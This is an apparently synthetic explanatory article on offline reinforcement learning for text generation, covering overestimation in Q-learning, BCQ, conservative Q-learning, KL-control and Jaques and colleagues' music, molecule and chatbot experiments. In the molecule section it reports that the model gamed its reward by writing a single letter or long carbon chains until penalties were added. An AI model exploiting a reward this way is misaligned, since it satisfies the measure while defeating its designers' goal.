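# Value-based offline reinforcement learning for language generation: KL-control, implicit Q-learning and their successors

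## Text generation as a decision problem, and why Q-learning fails on fixed data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions that bring in as much reward as possible over time. Normally the system acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts. In offline (or batch) reinforcement learning, it cannot try actions itself and has to find a better way of acting using only a fixed set of records of what somebody else did and what reward followed. In language generation, the records are logged text with rewards attached, for instance customer chats that did or did not end in a sale.

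Value-based methods estimate the future reward of each possible continuation of a text, then steer a language model towards the continuations with high estimates. Their appeal for dialogue is mostly practical. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that training a chatbot by trial and error needs live people to talk to it, which may cost too much at the scale training requires, while recordings of human conversations often exist already. But the estimates can be badly wrong for text that is not in the recordings, and Q-learning, the standard learning rule, favours such text when its value is overestimated.

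### A phone sale as a decision process

*CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) trained a sales chatbot on bargaining dialogues that crowd workers had acted out around real Craigslist advertisements. In one sample conversation, the buyer asks a few questions about an iPhone listed at $135, then says he can pay $100, and the seller has to answer. The score for a sale is ten times the sale price divided by the list price, so selling at $100 earns 7.4 points and selling at $120 earns 8.9. If the talks end in a rejection, the seller loses 20 points.

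Such a situation is usually described as a Markov decision process. The state $s$ is all the text so far, including the advertisement. The action $a$ is what the seller writes next. The reward $r$ is the number received after an action, which here is zero until the deal closes or collapses. The return is the sum of all rewards from now to the end of the conversation, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives each possible action a probability in each state, as a language model already does for the next piece of text. The behaviour policy is the one followed by whoever produced the logs.

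Two quantities carry the rest of the subject. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the seller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$ from then on. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ when the policy picks the first action too, so it is the average of the Q-values, weighted by the policy's own probabilities:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

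Suppose the buyer is certain to accept a formal offer at 100 dollars, but has only an 80% chance of accepting one at 120 dollars and would otherwise walk away. Without discounting, the cautious offer has a Q-value of 7.4 and the bold one has a Q-value of 0.8 × 8.9 − 0.2 × 20, or 3.1. Because the penalty for losing the buyer is 20, the bold offer is better only if the buyer accepts it more than about 95% of the time. For a seller who tosses a coin between the two offers, the state is worth about 5.3. A seller who knew the Q-values would make the cautious offer every time, and the state would then be worth 7.4. Value-based methods learn Q-values because good ones make it easy to choose an action.

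The formalism slightly idealizes the situation, because the text does not reveal how much the buyer is prepared to pay. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes text generation as a partially observable process, in which the history of tokens is only evidence about the true state. In practice, the network takes the whole history as input under either description.

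### Single tokens or whole replies

An action, meaning what the seller writes next, can be defined at two levels. At the token level, an action is a single word or word fragment from the model's fixed vocabulary, and a special token ends the turn. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), an early dialogue paper, used a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens and contrasted this with video-game tasks, where the player may have about 8 moves. At the utterance level, an action is an entire reply. With 20,000 tokens there are about 10^43 possible ten-token replies, which is too many for any program to list, and nearly all of them are gibberish.

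A token-level method can find the best token with little compute, because a network can output a value for each of 20,000 tokens in a single pass. An utterance-level method can only compare a handful of candidate replies proposed by another model, but it makes fewer decisions. For a seller who speaks six times, at thirty tokens a reply, the utterance-level method makes six choices and the token-level method makes 180, which gives errors thirty times as many steps to build up.

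When each action is a token, transitions within a reply are deterministic because the next state is just the old text with the new token added. Uncertainty enters only when the bot ends its turn and the other speaker answers. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) describes how to compute the next state's value in both cases. In the middle of a reply, the value comes from the bot's own choices for its next token. At the last token, the method appends the human's logged answer to the conversation and uses the values for the first token of the bot's next reply. When each action is a whole utterance, every transition includes the other speaker's answer, so none is deterministic.

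### The Bellman equation and the loss

Q-learning, which goes back to Chris Watkins's work of 1989, aims straight at the Q-values of the best possible policy, written $Q^*$. They satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the states $s'$ that may follow. Within a reply, each token leads to only one next state, so no averaging is needed. For example, with no discount and no immediate reward, the value of writing "do" after "I can" equals the value of the best token to write after "I can do".

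To turn the equation into a training procedure, one takes a neural network $Q_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ and reduces the squared gap between its two sides over the transitions in the dataset $D$:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a'), \qquad L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim D}\left[\left(Q_\theta(s,a) - y\right)^2\right]$$

The bar over $\theta$ in the training target $y$ marks the target network, a lagged copy of the same network. The programmer either refreshes it periodically (Levine and colleagues give every thousand iterations as an example) or updates it as a slow moving average of the current parameters. Without the lag, each update to the network would also shift its training target. The target still contains a value estimate, and training one value estimate on another is called bootstrapping.

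Q-learning looks well suited to old data because this loss does not depend on who chose the logged action $a$. The log supplies $a$, the reward and the next state, but $a'$ comes from a maximum over the full vocabulary. That includes thousands of tokens that nobody wrote in that context, and the network has to estimate a value for each of them.

### How the maximum turns noise into optimism

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) introduced the term extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* for the unrealistic values that a network assigns to state-action pairs missing from its data. They attribute it partly to the lack of data itself, since an estimate can be arbitrarily bad when there are no similar examples. Scarce data also distort estimates of what follows an action. In chat logs almost every context occurs once, with one human answer, so if a buyer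 happened to be in a generous mood, the estimate treats that answer as typical of all buyers. Even when the data cover an action, the loss weights it by how often it appears in the log, so the value estimate may be poor for a policy that uses the action far more often.

Errors of this kind can be too low or too high, but taking the maximum favours the high ones. Suppose a seller in the log wrote "I can do 100". After "I can do", the network outputs 20,000 values, and training on this example has corrected only the value of "100". The others are guesses carried over from different contexts. Suppose the network gives an irrelevant token a value of 11, although no sale at or below the list price can earn more than 10. The maximum selects the 11. The loss then pulls the value of "do" towards 11, and a later update pulls the value of "can" towards the new value of "do". In time the error reaches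 the start of the reply and passes through the buyer's last message into the seller's previous turn. An equally large underestimate would have had no effect, because the maximum would not select it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the same backward spread, in which a biased update to one state raises the values of the states that lead to it.

The bias follows mathematically from taking a maximum over noisy estimates, whatever network produces them. *Adapting Double Q-Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains it with Jensen's inequality: if the noise averages out to zero, the expected maximum of the estimates is never below the maximum of the true values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves a lower bound for states in which all $m$ actions have the same true value. If the estimates are right on average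 but have a mean squared error of $C$, their maximum exceeds the true value by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. The bias typically grows with the number of actions, even though this bound shrinks, which van Hasselt and colleagues call an artefact of the worst-case construction.

Suppose every action has a true value of 0 and the estimation errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The expected maximum estimate is then about 1.4 over 8 actions and about 4 over 20,000. This growth depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are instead uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the bias in the maximum over $m$ actions is $\epsilon(m-1)/(m+1)$, which at the same standard deviation rises only from 1.35 for 8 actions to 1.73 for 20,000. A large vocabulary therefore does the most harm when a few errors are very large, and such errors are hard to rule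 out with so many untested tokens.

If the reply is 30 tokens long, with no discounting and no reward, every true value is still 0. At the last token, the estimates scatter around 0 and their maximum is about 4, which becomes the target for the previous token. If the estimates there scatter around 4 in the same way, their maximum is about 8. Over 30 tokens the bias reaches about 120, compared with 43 over 30 turns of a game with 8 possible moves per turn. A discount factor of 0.99 only reduces the 120 to about 104.

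The calculation makes three strong assumptions: errors are fresh and independent at each position, the maximum is always taken over the whole vocabulary, and, least obviously, the network spreads the inflated target to tokens outside the log. If only the logged token's estimate moved to the target while the estimates for all other tokens stayed scattered around 0, the value at the start of the reply would be the largest of 30 × 20,000 draws, which is still below 5. Real networks presumably fall somewhere between these cases, since they share most of their parameters across tokens. Their errors are not independent either. If a network overestimated every token's value equally, the ranking of tokens and the resulting text would not change. As van Hasselt and colleagues stress, errors ruin a policy when they differ from one state and action to another, because bootstrapping then passes on wrong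 information about which states are better.

### Why trial and error helps and more logs may not

Overestimating a token's value does limited damage when the system can try the token. The seller says the absurd token, the buyer is confused, the reward is lower than predicted, and the next update lowers the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can even be useful in that setting, since they lead the learner to explore where it knows little. A fixed dataset doesn't show how the buyer would have reacted, so the error stays in the targets and every further round of training builds on it.

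Levine and colleagues distinguish between unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states, a distinction that applies well to text. During training, only the actions are unfamiliar to the Q-function, because each $s'$ in the loss is a logged text. Once the bot is in use, the states become unfamiliar too, because one strange token puts it in a context that no logged speaker reached, where all its estimates are less reliable. Accurate training values would not fully prevent the bot from reaching such states.

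Fujimoto and colleagues triggered the problem easily when they trained DDPG, a standard algorithm, to move a simulated one-legged robot. In one test, two agents learned side by side from identical data, but only one of them collected it. The agent that collected no data performed markedly worse in every trial. In another test, the data came from an expert, which should have made learning easier, yet the agent soon preferred actions that the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. Levine and colleagues reproduce a related result for a simulated running robot, whose performance first improves with training and then collapses. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the collapse, so ordinary overfitting does not explain it.

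Q-learning on fixed data can fail with discrete actions as well as with the continuous movements of robot joints. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that, on several Atari games with logs from a single behaviour policy, existing algorithms did worse than that policy. In text generation, the plain Q-learning chatbot of Jaques and colleagues drifted into phrases very unlike the language in its data, such as "where did you say to me?"

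Q-learning can work on fixed data, and it can overestimate values even when the agent is free to explore. Levine and colleagues cite a robotic grasping system that learned well by Q-learning from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice on the robot still improved it considerably. Van Hasselt and colleagues found large overestimates in Atari agents that could explore, and the agents' scores dropped when the overestimation began. Exploration provides a steady source of correction, but it may not keep up with the errors.

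Their own remedy, double Q-learning, uses one network to select the best action and another to evaluate it, so an action that the first network overrates by luck gets a fair score from the second. This works to the extent that the two networks make different mistakes. In the 2019 paper, Jaques and colleagues point out that if the Q-network starts from a pretrained language model, it is not clear where a second, independent one should come from. In the calculation above, two networks whose errors had a correlation of 0.9 would still leave 3.6 of the original bias of 4. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) lists double Q-learning and target networks among the tools of online learning, and treats the maximisation over unobserved actions as a problem that needs its own methods.

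### Restricting the actions

*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) groups such methods by where they intervene. Some keep the policy close to the behaviour policy, others learn deliberately low value estimates, and a few avoid the problem by evaluating and improving the policy only once.

Batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQ, from the paper by Fujimoto and colleagues, belongs to the first group. In its simplest form, for problems small enough to keep all values in a table, it changes one thing in the Q-learning target. The maximum covers only those actions that the batch $\mathcal{B}$ contains for the next state:

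$$r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{B}} Q(s',a')$$

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, if the environment is deterministic and the data consist of complete trajectories, this rule finds the best policy the batch can support, and that this policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the batch. The rule is still not useful for text as it stands, first because the other speaker is not deterministic, so the proof does not apply to dialogue. Second, if each context appears only once in the batch, the rule allows only one next token in each, and the resulting policy repeats the batch.

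The full version of BCQ loosens the restriction by training a generative model to imitate the actions in the data. It samples $n$ plausible actions from this model, adjusts each slightly, and takes the one with the highest Q-value. When $n$ is 1 and the adjustment is zero, this is close to pure imitation. As $n$ and the allowed adjustment grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning. Using fewer candidates also reduces the overestimation caused by taking a maximum. In the earlier calculation, the bias over 10 candidates is about 1.5 instead of 4, and plausible candidates should have smaller errors to begin with. In the robot experiments, BCQ was the only method to match or beat the behaviour policy on every task, though simple imitation did better when the data came from an expert. The adjustment doesn't apply to text, because tokens are discrete, and a pretrained language model can replace the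 generative model. Jaques and colleagues built such a version as a baseline.

A softer way to restrict actions is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference distribution. The standard measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a policy $q$ and a reference $p$ over the same set of outcomes it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x)\left(\log q(x) - \log p(x)\right)$$

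The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If the reference splits its probability evenly between "100" and "120" and the policy moves to 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence is 0.37 in natural-log units. The measure is not symmetric, because it weights the differences in log probability by the policy's probabilities. It is therefore large when the policy often uses tokens that are nearly impossible under the reference, and infinite if the policy uses a token that has zero probability under the reference. KL-control, the method behind the first dialogue systems of this kind, subtracts a penalty of this form from the reward and uses a pretrained language model as the reference.

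Any such constraint has a drawback, because, as Levine and colleagues observe, the behaviour policy and everything close to it may be much worse than the best policy one could learn from the same data. For example, a bot that must sound like the average seller in the log may also be limited to bargaining about as well as that seller.

### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, leaves the policy alone and corrects the values. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual loss, with a weight $\alpha$. Writing $y$ for the bootstrapped target, the most common form is

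$$\min_Q \; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\left[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat\pi_\beta}\, Q(s,a)\right] + \frac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - y\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\hat\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy estimated from the data. The first term inside the penalty is a smooth version of the maximum over all actions, and minimising it pushes Q-values down. The push on each action is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, so it is about 55 times as strong for a token with an inflated value of 4 as for a token with a value of 0. The second term pushes the values of logged actions back up. When the actions are tokens, as Snell and colleagues note, the penalty is identical to the cross-entropy loss used in ordinary language-model training, with Q-values in place of the model's scores, and it takes no more computation.

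Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough $\alpha$, the method does not overestimate its own policy's value on average over that policy's actions. It may still overestimate individual logged actions, because the second term raises their values. Kumar and colleagues also show that the penalty widens the gap between the values of logged and unlogged actions, which keeps the policy near the data without a separate model of the behaviour policy. They count this as an advantage over methods like BCQ, since such a model is hard to fit when the data come from many sources. That argument is weaker for language, where good pretrained models are readily available.

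The proofs assume, for simplicity, that every action has some probability in the data at every state. Chat logs fall far short of this, so for text the guarantee is better read as motivation. The penalty also cannot distinguish a nonsensical token from a good one that no logged speaker used. It lowers the values of both, so the right $\alpha$ depends on how often unlogged text is good.

The evidence in the original paper comes from robots and games. With 1 per cent of a large log of Atari play, CQL scored 14,012 on Q*bert and 61 on Breakout, while the best earlier methods scored 384 and 11. With 10 per cent of the log, the advantage was smaller, and an older method scored higher on two of the five games, Seaquest and Asterix. This fits the diagnosis, since unseen actions matter most when data are scarce. But these games offer only a few moves at a time, so the results are weak evidence of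 how CQL would handle a vocabulary of 20,000.

A third remedy is to evaluate only actions that occur in the data and estimate the value of the best one with expectile regression, which uses a squared loss that weights errors above and below the estimate differently. Snell and colleagues brought this approach to language models.

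## KL-control before dialogue, 2016 to 2017: the derivation

The first dialogue systems to use KL-control took it from work on generating melodies and molecules. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) started from recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and keep a running summary of it. They trained one on a corpus of 30,000 songs to predict the next note, and it was 92 per cent accurate on held-out data. But when it composed its own melodies, 63 per cent of its notes were in passages that repeated one note excessively.

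### Rewards that nobody fully trusts

Reinforcement learning could discourage the repetition, but it needs a reward, and no formula measures whether a tune is pleasant. Jaques and colleagues therefore wrote rules based on a composition textbook. The rules reward a melody for staying in key, starting on the tonic (the home note of the key), resolving large leaps and repeating short motifs, and penalise it for repeating one note too often. They describe the rules as incomplete, and a tune could obey all of them and still be dull. If a network were trained only to maximise this reward, nothing in the reward would preserve what else it had learned from real songs.

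Earlier projects in translation and dialogue had also started from a pretrained network, but reinforcement learning then overwrote its weights. Sequence Tutor keeps a frozen copy, the "Reward RNN", which supplies the prior $p(a|s)$, the probability that the pretrained network assigned to each next note. The pretrained weights also initialize the Q-network and its target network.

### From a penalty on sequences to a rule for tokens

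Let $\tau$ be a whole sequence, $r(\tau)$ its total reward, $p(\tau)$ its probability under the prior and $q(\tau)$ its probability under the new policy. KL-control looks for the $q$ that maximises

$$L(q) = \frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}\left[r(\tau)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The constant $c$ weights reward against closeness to the prior. A large $c$ shrinks the reward, which keeps the policy close to the pretrained model.

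The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and so is the penalty. At each step the policy therefore receives

$$\frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a|s) - \log \pi(a|s)$$

The middle term rewards tokens that are likely under the pretrained model. The last term is larger for tokens that the policy rarely picks, so on average it rewards variety. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the pretrained model gives it 0.05, the two terms together subtract $\log 10$, about 2.3, from the reward for choosing it. The token is worth choosing only if it brings more than 2.3 in other reward.

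The best policy is easiest to find from the end of the sequence. At the last token nothing follows, so write $\Psi(a) = r(s,a)/c + \log p(a|s)$ for everything that a token brings in apart from the $-\log\pi$ term. The quantity to maximise can be rearranged as

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\left[\Psi(a) - \log \pi(a)\right] = \log \sum_a e^{\Psi(a)} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(a) = \frac{e^{\Psi(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\Psi(b)}}$$

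Only the divergence depends on the policy, and it is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It is a softmax, the same function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities. The remaining term is the value of the state, the log-sum-exp $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{\Psi(s,a)}$.

One token earlier, the argument is the same, except that each token also leads to a next state $s'$ whose value is now known:

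$$\Psi(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a|s) + V(s')$$

Working backwards in this way gives the best policy at every position, with no average over next states, as within a chatbot's reply.

Multiplying the token probabilities along a sequence cancels the intermediate values and leaves $\pi^*(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/c}$. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, prove the same result directly for whole texts, for the KL penalty that later became common in training language models on human feedback. If two melodies are equally likely under the prior and one earns $c$ more reward, it becomes $e$ times as likely as the other. Every sequence the prior allowed remains possible. Korbak and colleagues note that plain reward maximisation, by contrast, can produce a model that repeats a single nonsensical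 sequence because that sequence scores well.

### Where the prior enters

Jaques and colleagues turned this into three learning algorithms. All three adjust the value of a token $a$ towards a target, but they differ in where they put the prior. The algorithms also use a discount factor $\gamma$ that is not in the derivation, so the formula for whole sequences no longer holds exactly.

| Algorithm | Target for the token $a$ | Weight of a token when generating |
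|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a log-prior reward | $r/c + \log p(a \mid s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ | $e^{Q(s,a)}$ |
| Ψ-learning | $r/c + \log p(a \mid s) + \gamma \log \sum_{a'} e^{\Psi(s',a')}$ | $e^{\Psi(s,a)}$ |
| G-learning | $r/c + \gamma \log \sum_{a'} p(a' \mid s')\, e^{G(s',a')}$ | $p(a \mid s)\, e^{G(s,a)}$ |

Log-prior Q-learning, which Jaques and colleagues call the most naive option, treats the prior as an additional reward and leaves out the entropy term. Its best policy always picks the same token in the same context. Because this makes the music monotonous, they sampled from a softmax over the Q-values after training, although those values are calculated on the assumption that the policy will pick the best token at every later step.

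Ψ-learning keeps the entropy term and stores the prior inside the learned value. G-learning leaves the prior out of the network and looks up $p$ whenever it computes a target or generates a token, so $G$ represents only reward and what follows. The two values are related by $\Psi = \log p + G$, and if both networks learned them perfectly, they would produce identical policies.

Ψ-learning and G-learning both predate Sequence Tutor, and the original methods used the KL penalty differently. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010) introduced Ψ-learning in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, with the previous iteration's policy as the prior. Their penalty limits how far the policy moves in each iteration but not in total, and over many iterations Ψ tends to minus infinity for every inferior action. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) introduced G-learning in *Taming the Noise in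 Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*. They used a uniform prior over moves in small mazes and relaxed the penalty as data accumulated. Sequence Tutor uses a fixed, pretrained prior, so its penalty preserves what the network learned from data.

### Melodies and molecules

For the music experiment, Jaques and colleagues set $c$ to 0.5 because they liked how the resulting melodies sounded. They then generated 100,000 melodies from each model and checked them against the rules.

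| Measure | Pretrained | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessively repeated stretches | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies that start on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Large leaps that the melody resolves | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies with a single highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
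| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |

The repetition almost vanished because the penalty for it was 100. Dividing by 0.5 makes this a penalty of 200 in the exponent, which outweighs any preference in the prior. A single highest note earned a reward of only 3 at the end of the melody, and Jaques and colleagues suggest that this is probably why the measure did not improve. The discount factor of 0.5 probably contributed, because it halves a reward for each note of delay, so a note played ten steps before the end receives about a thousandth of the credit.

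In an online listening test with 192 ratings, people preferred the melodies from all three tuned models to those from the pretrained one. They also preferred Q and Ψ to G, but showed no significant preference between Q and Ψ, which differ by an entropy term.

G-learning's weak results are harder to explain. Jaques and colleagues suggest that its melodies still contained repeated notes because it multiplies the network's output by the prior, which strongly favours repetition. But an accurate Ψ contains the same factor. The pretrained weights from which every model started may have contributed. They made the G-network's first outputs reproduce the prior, so multiplying by the prior again would count it twice. With two possible notes whose prior probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, the more likely note would start with a probability of about 0.99.

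To see whether the models had kept what they learned from songs, Jaques and colleagues also trained a model on the rules alone. The pretrained network gave that model's notes an average log probability of −3.65, about what random choice among the 38 possible actions would give. The three models with a prior stayed above that level through 3 million training steps. G-learning stayed highest but received slightly less reward. The listening test did not include the rules-only model, so the test is not evidence that the prior made the music more pleasant.

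The second experiment generated drug-like molecules written as strings of characters, in which amphetamine, for instance, is "CC(N)Cc1ccccc1". The reward covered chemical validity, ease of synthesis and two measures of suitability as a drug. During development the model exploited this reward by repeatedly writing the single letter "N", or by writing long chains of carbon, which score unrealistically high on one of the measures. Jaques and colleagues added penalties for strings shorter than any in the training data and for runs of carbon longer than any in that data.

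The final model, trained with Ψ-learning, raised the share of valid molecules from 30.3 to 35.8 per cent. Average logP, a measure of how a molecule divides between water and octanol, rose from 2.07 to 4.21, and the penalty for difficult synthesis fell from 2.77 to 1.79. A broader score for drug-likeness dropped from 0.678 to 0.417 because the model favoured simple molecules with a lot of carbon. The prior can discourage strings that look unlike the training data, but carbon is very common in that data, so the prior did little to prevent this exploit.

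Both experiments were online. The models generated their own sequences, occasionally choosing a random token, and a program scored the results. Training on a stored pool of these sequences could therefore correct the values of tokens the models had overestimated. But like ordinary Q-learning, the three algorithms can learn from sequences from any source, which later allowed Jaques and colleagues to train on logged human chats.

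### How much error the prior absorbs

Without new attempts to correct the values, only the prior limits the effect of their errors. Suppose three tokens in some context have prior probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and G-values of 0, 1 and 3. Multiplying each prior probability by $e^G$ gives weights of 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12. The third token is now about twelve times as likely as before, although it is still the least likely of the three.

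If the example also includes a nonsensical token with a prior probability of one in a million, and the network wrongly assigns it a value of 10, its weight is 0.022 and the policy picks it about 1 per cent of the time. If the wrong value is 15, the weight is 3.3 and the policy picks it about two thirds of the time.

The value that the state passes back to earlier tokens follows the same pattern. It is 0.52 without the nonsensical token, 0.54 with a false value of 10 and 1.60 with a false value of 15. An ordinary maximum over the G-values would have risen from 3 to 10 and then 15. In general, because of the prior, an error has little effect until the false value reaches roughly $\log(1/p)$, which is 13.8 for a token with a prior probability of one in a million and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Beyond that point, each further unit of error raises the state's value by almost one unit.

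This limit applies to values already divided by $c$, so with the music setting of 0.5, an error of about 7 in the original reward is enough to reach 13.8. Even below the limit, small probabilities add up over a reply. If a token with a 1.3 per cent chance were available at each of thirty positions, about a third of replies would contain it at least once.

Errors are worse when many tokens share them. If 10,000 tokens each have a prior probability of one in a million and a value wrongly estimated at 10, their combined prior probability is 1 per cent, but the policy gives them 99 per cent of its probability. The logarithm of their combined prior probability determines how large an error the prior can suppress, and a vocabulary of 20,000 contains many rare tokens.

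### What the soft backup contributes

In their 2019 dialogue paper, Jaques and colleagues argue that Ψ-learning overestimates future reward less than Q-learning because it avoids a hard maximum over noisy values. They cite soft Q-learning, which adds an entropy bonus to the reward and has no prior. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues present that method in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) and list better exploration and easier transfer between tasks as its benefits.

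The argument does not hold for log-sum-exp in general. The sum contains the exponential of the largest value plus other positive terms, so its logarithm can never be below the maximum. If 20,000 tokens all have a value of 0, the maximum is 0 and the log-sum-exp is 9.9. In soft Q-learning, that excess is a legitimate bonus for having many options. In an estimate of reward, all of it is overestimation, and bootstrapping would add it again at every token.

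The log-sum-exp is less sensitive to noise than the maximum. With independent normal errors of standard deviation 1 on those 20,000 values, the log-sum-exp rises from 9.9 to about 10.4, while the maximum rises from 0 to about 4. Weighting by a prior keeps this advantage, and because the weights sum to one, it also removes the inflation. The result lies between the prior's average value and the maximum, and for errors of this size the expected bias is at most 0.5. The benefit is proportionally smaller for larger errors. If the standard deviation is 10 and the prior is uniform, the bias is still about 30, compared with 40 for the maximum.

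Most experiments that support soft backups use versions that cannot exceed the maximum. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (Song, Parr and Carin, 2018) replaced the maximum in a standard Atari agent with either an average that gives more weight to higher values or mellowmax. Mellowmax is the logarithm of the mean exponential, or a log-sum-exp with a uniform prior. On Asterix, a game known for overestimation, the score rose from 197 to 8,868 with the weighted average and to 11,204 with mellowmax. Both also beat the maximum on the other five games.

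The softness still needs tuning. When Song and colleagues made the weighted average very soft in an agent that also used double Q-learning, the agent scored 272 on Seaquest, compared with 5,695 when it used the maximum. *Stabilizing Q Learning Via Soft Mellowmax Operator* (2020) proves that mellowmax can lower the overestimate by at most $\log(n)/\omega$, where $n$ is the number of actions and $\omega$ controls how closely mellowmax follows the maximum. The paper also warns that mellowmax may smooth too much.

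Fox and colleagues explain why no single penalty strength works throughout training. Taking the best of several noisy estimates is too optimistic, while averaging over the prior is too pessimistic, because it assumes the system will keep acting as the prior does. A penalty strength in between gives an unbiased target, and the penalty needed becomes weaker as the estimates improve. In mazes with noisy costs, G-learning on such a schedule had less bias and found better routes than ordinary Q-learning, double Q-learning and the original Ψ-learning. Those agents kept collecting samples of every move, but a fixed log never provides more evidence about an unlogged token, so the reason for relaxing the penalty no longer applies.

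The worked example also shows that most of the protection against a false value comes from the prior. Log-prior Q-learning takes a hard maximum, but over values that include $\log p$. It passes back −0.24 without the nonsensical token, still −0.24 when that token's false value is 10, and 1.2 when it is 15. This protects nearly as well as the soft version, provided the network has the correct $\log p$ for a token it may never have seen.

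G-learning meets this condition automatically because it multiplies every token's weight by the frozen prior. In Ψ-learning and log-prior Q-learning, the target contains $\log p$ only for the chosen token. The values of all other tokens depend on generalisation from the chosen ones or on the pretrained weights, whose scores equal $\log p$ up to a constant in each context. Later updates can change those scores. If the value of the one-in-a-million token drifts from −13.8 to 0, the prior no longer suppresses that token, and no term in the loss restores the lower value.

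The music models had 38 actions and explored constantly during training, so they could correct such drift. This may be why the explicit prior gave G-learning no advantage there. The chatbots of 2019 used the other two algorithms with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens and no exploration, so they depended much more on what their networks had retained from pretraining.

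## Learning from logged human chats, 2019 to 2020

Two years after the music experiments, Jaques and colleagues used KL-control to train chatbots from a fixed log of conversations. They called the method Way Off-Policy learning because the log came from many older bots whose language differed considerably from the new policy's. They released a preprint in 2019 and presented a version with more data and a new round of human ratings at the EMNLP conference in 2020.

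### More than 40 chatbots and their users

Jaques and colleagues first trained more than 40 chatbots with supervised learning on film dialogue and casual Reddit conversations. They put the bots on a website where people could chat with them and vote individual replies up or down. The log held 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply in 2019, and 46,061 by 2020. To keep the new bots from learning bad behavior from abusive users, they filtered out profanity, one-character messages and invalid input, which left 45,179 pairs.

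In this log, the actions are the words the older bots wrote, and the reactions come from humans. If the average reply had ten tokens, the 2020 log would contain about 450,000 actions, or about 23 for each of the 20,000 tokens in the vocabulary. These actions would be spread over nearly as many contexts.

The new policy uses a hierarchical recurrent network called VHRED. One part encodes each message as a vector, a second tracks the conversation by reading these vectors in sequence, and a third writes the reply one token at a time. A random vector, drawn once per reply, adds variety. The network reads the last five utterances and writes at most 30 tokens per reply. Jaques and colleagues chose it over a transformer because it had worked better on these datasets. The main 2020 experiments used a version with 76.6 million parameters. The 2019 ratings came from a version with 95.4 million parameters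 and extra training to help it follow the sentiment and meaning of a conversation. As in Sequence Tutor, the pretrained network supplied both the frozen prior and the starting weights.

The training target links the last token of a reply to the bot's next turn through the human's logged answer, so a remark can in principle receive credit for a good reaction several turns later. In practice, very little of that credit remained, because the discount factor was 0.5, the same as for the melodies, and it applied at every token. The first token of a ten-token reply received about a thousandth of the value of the bot's next turn.

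The heavy discount also reduces overestimation. In the earlier example of a 30-token reply, it keeps the total bias below 8 instead of 120. Bootstrapping was therefore less of a problem for these chatbots than it would be for a system that plans over a whole conversation.

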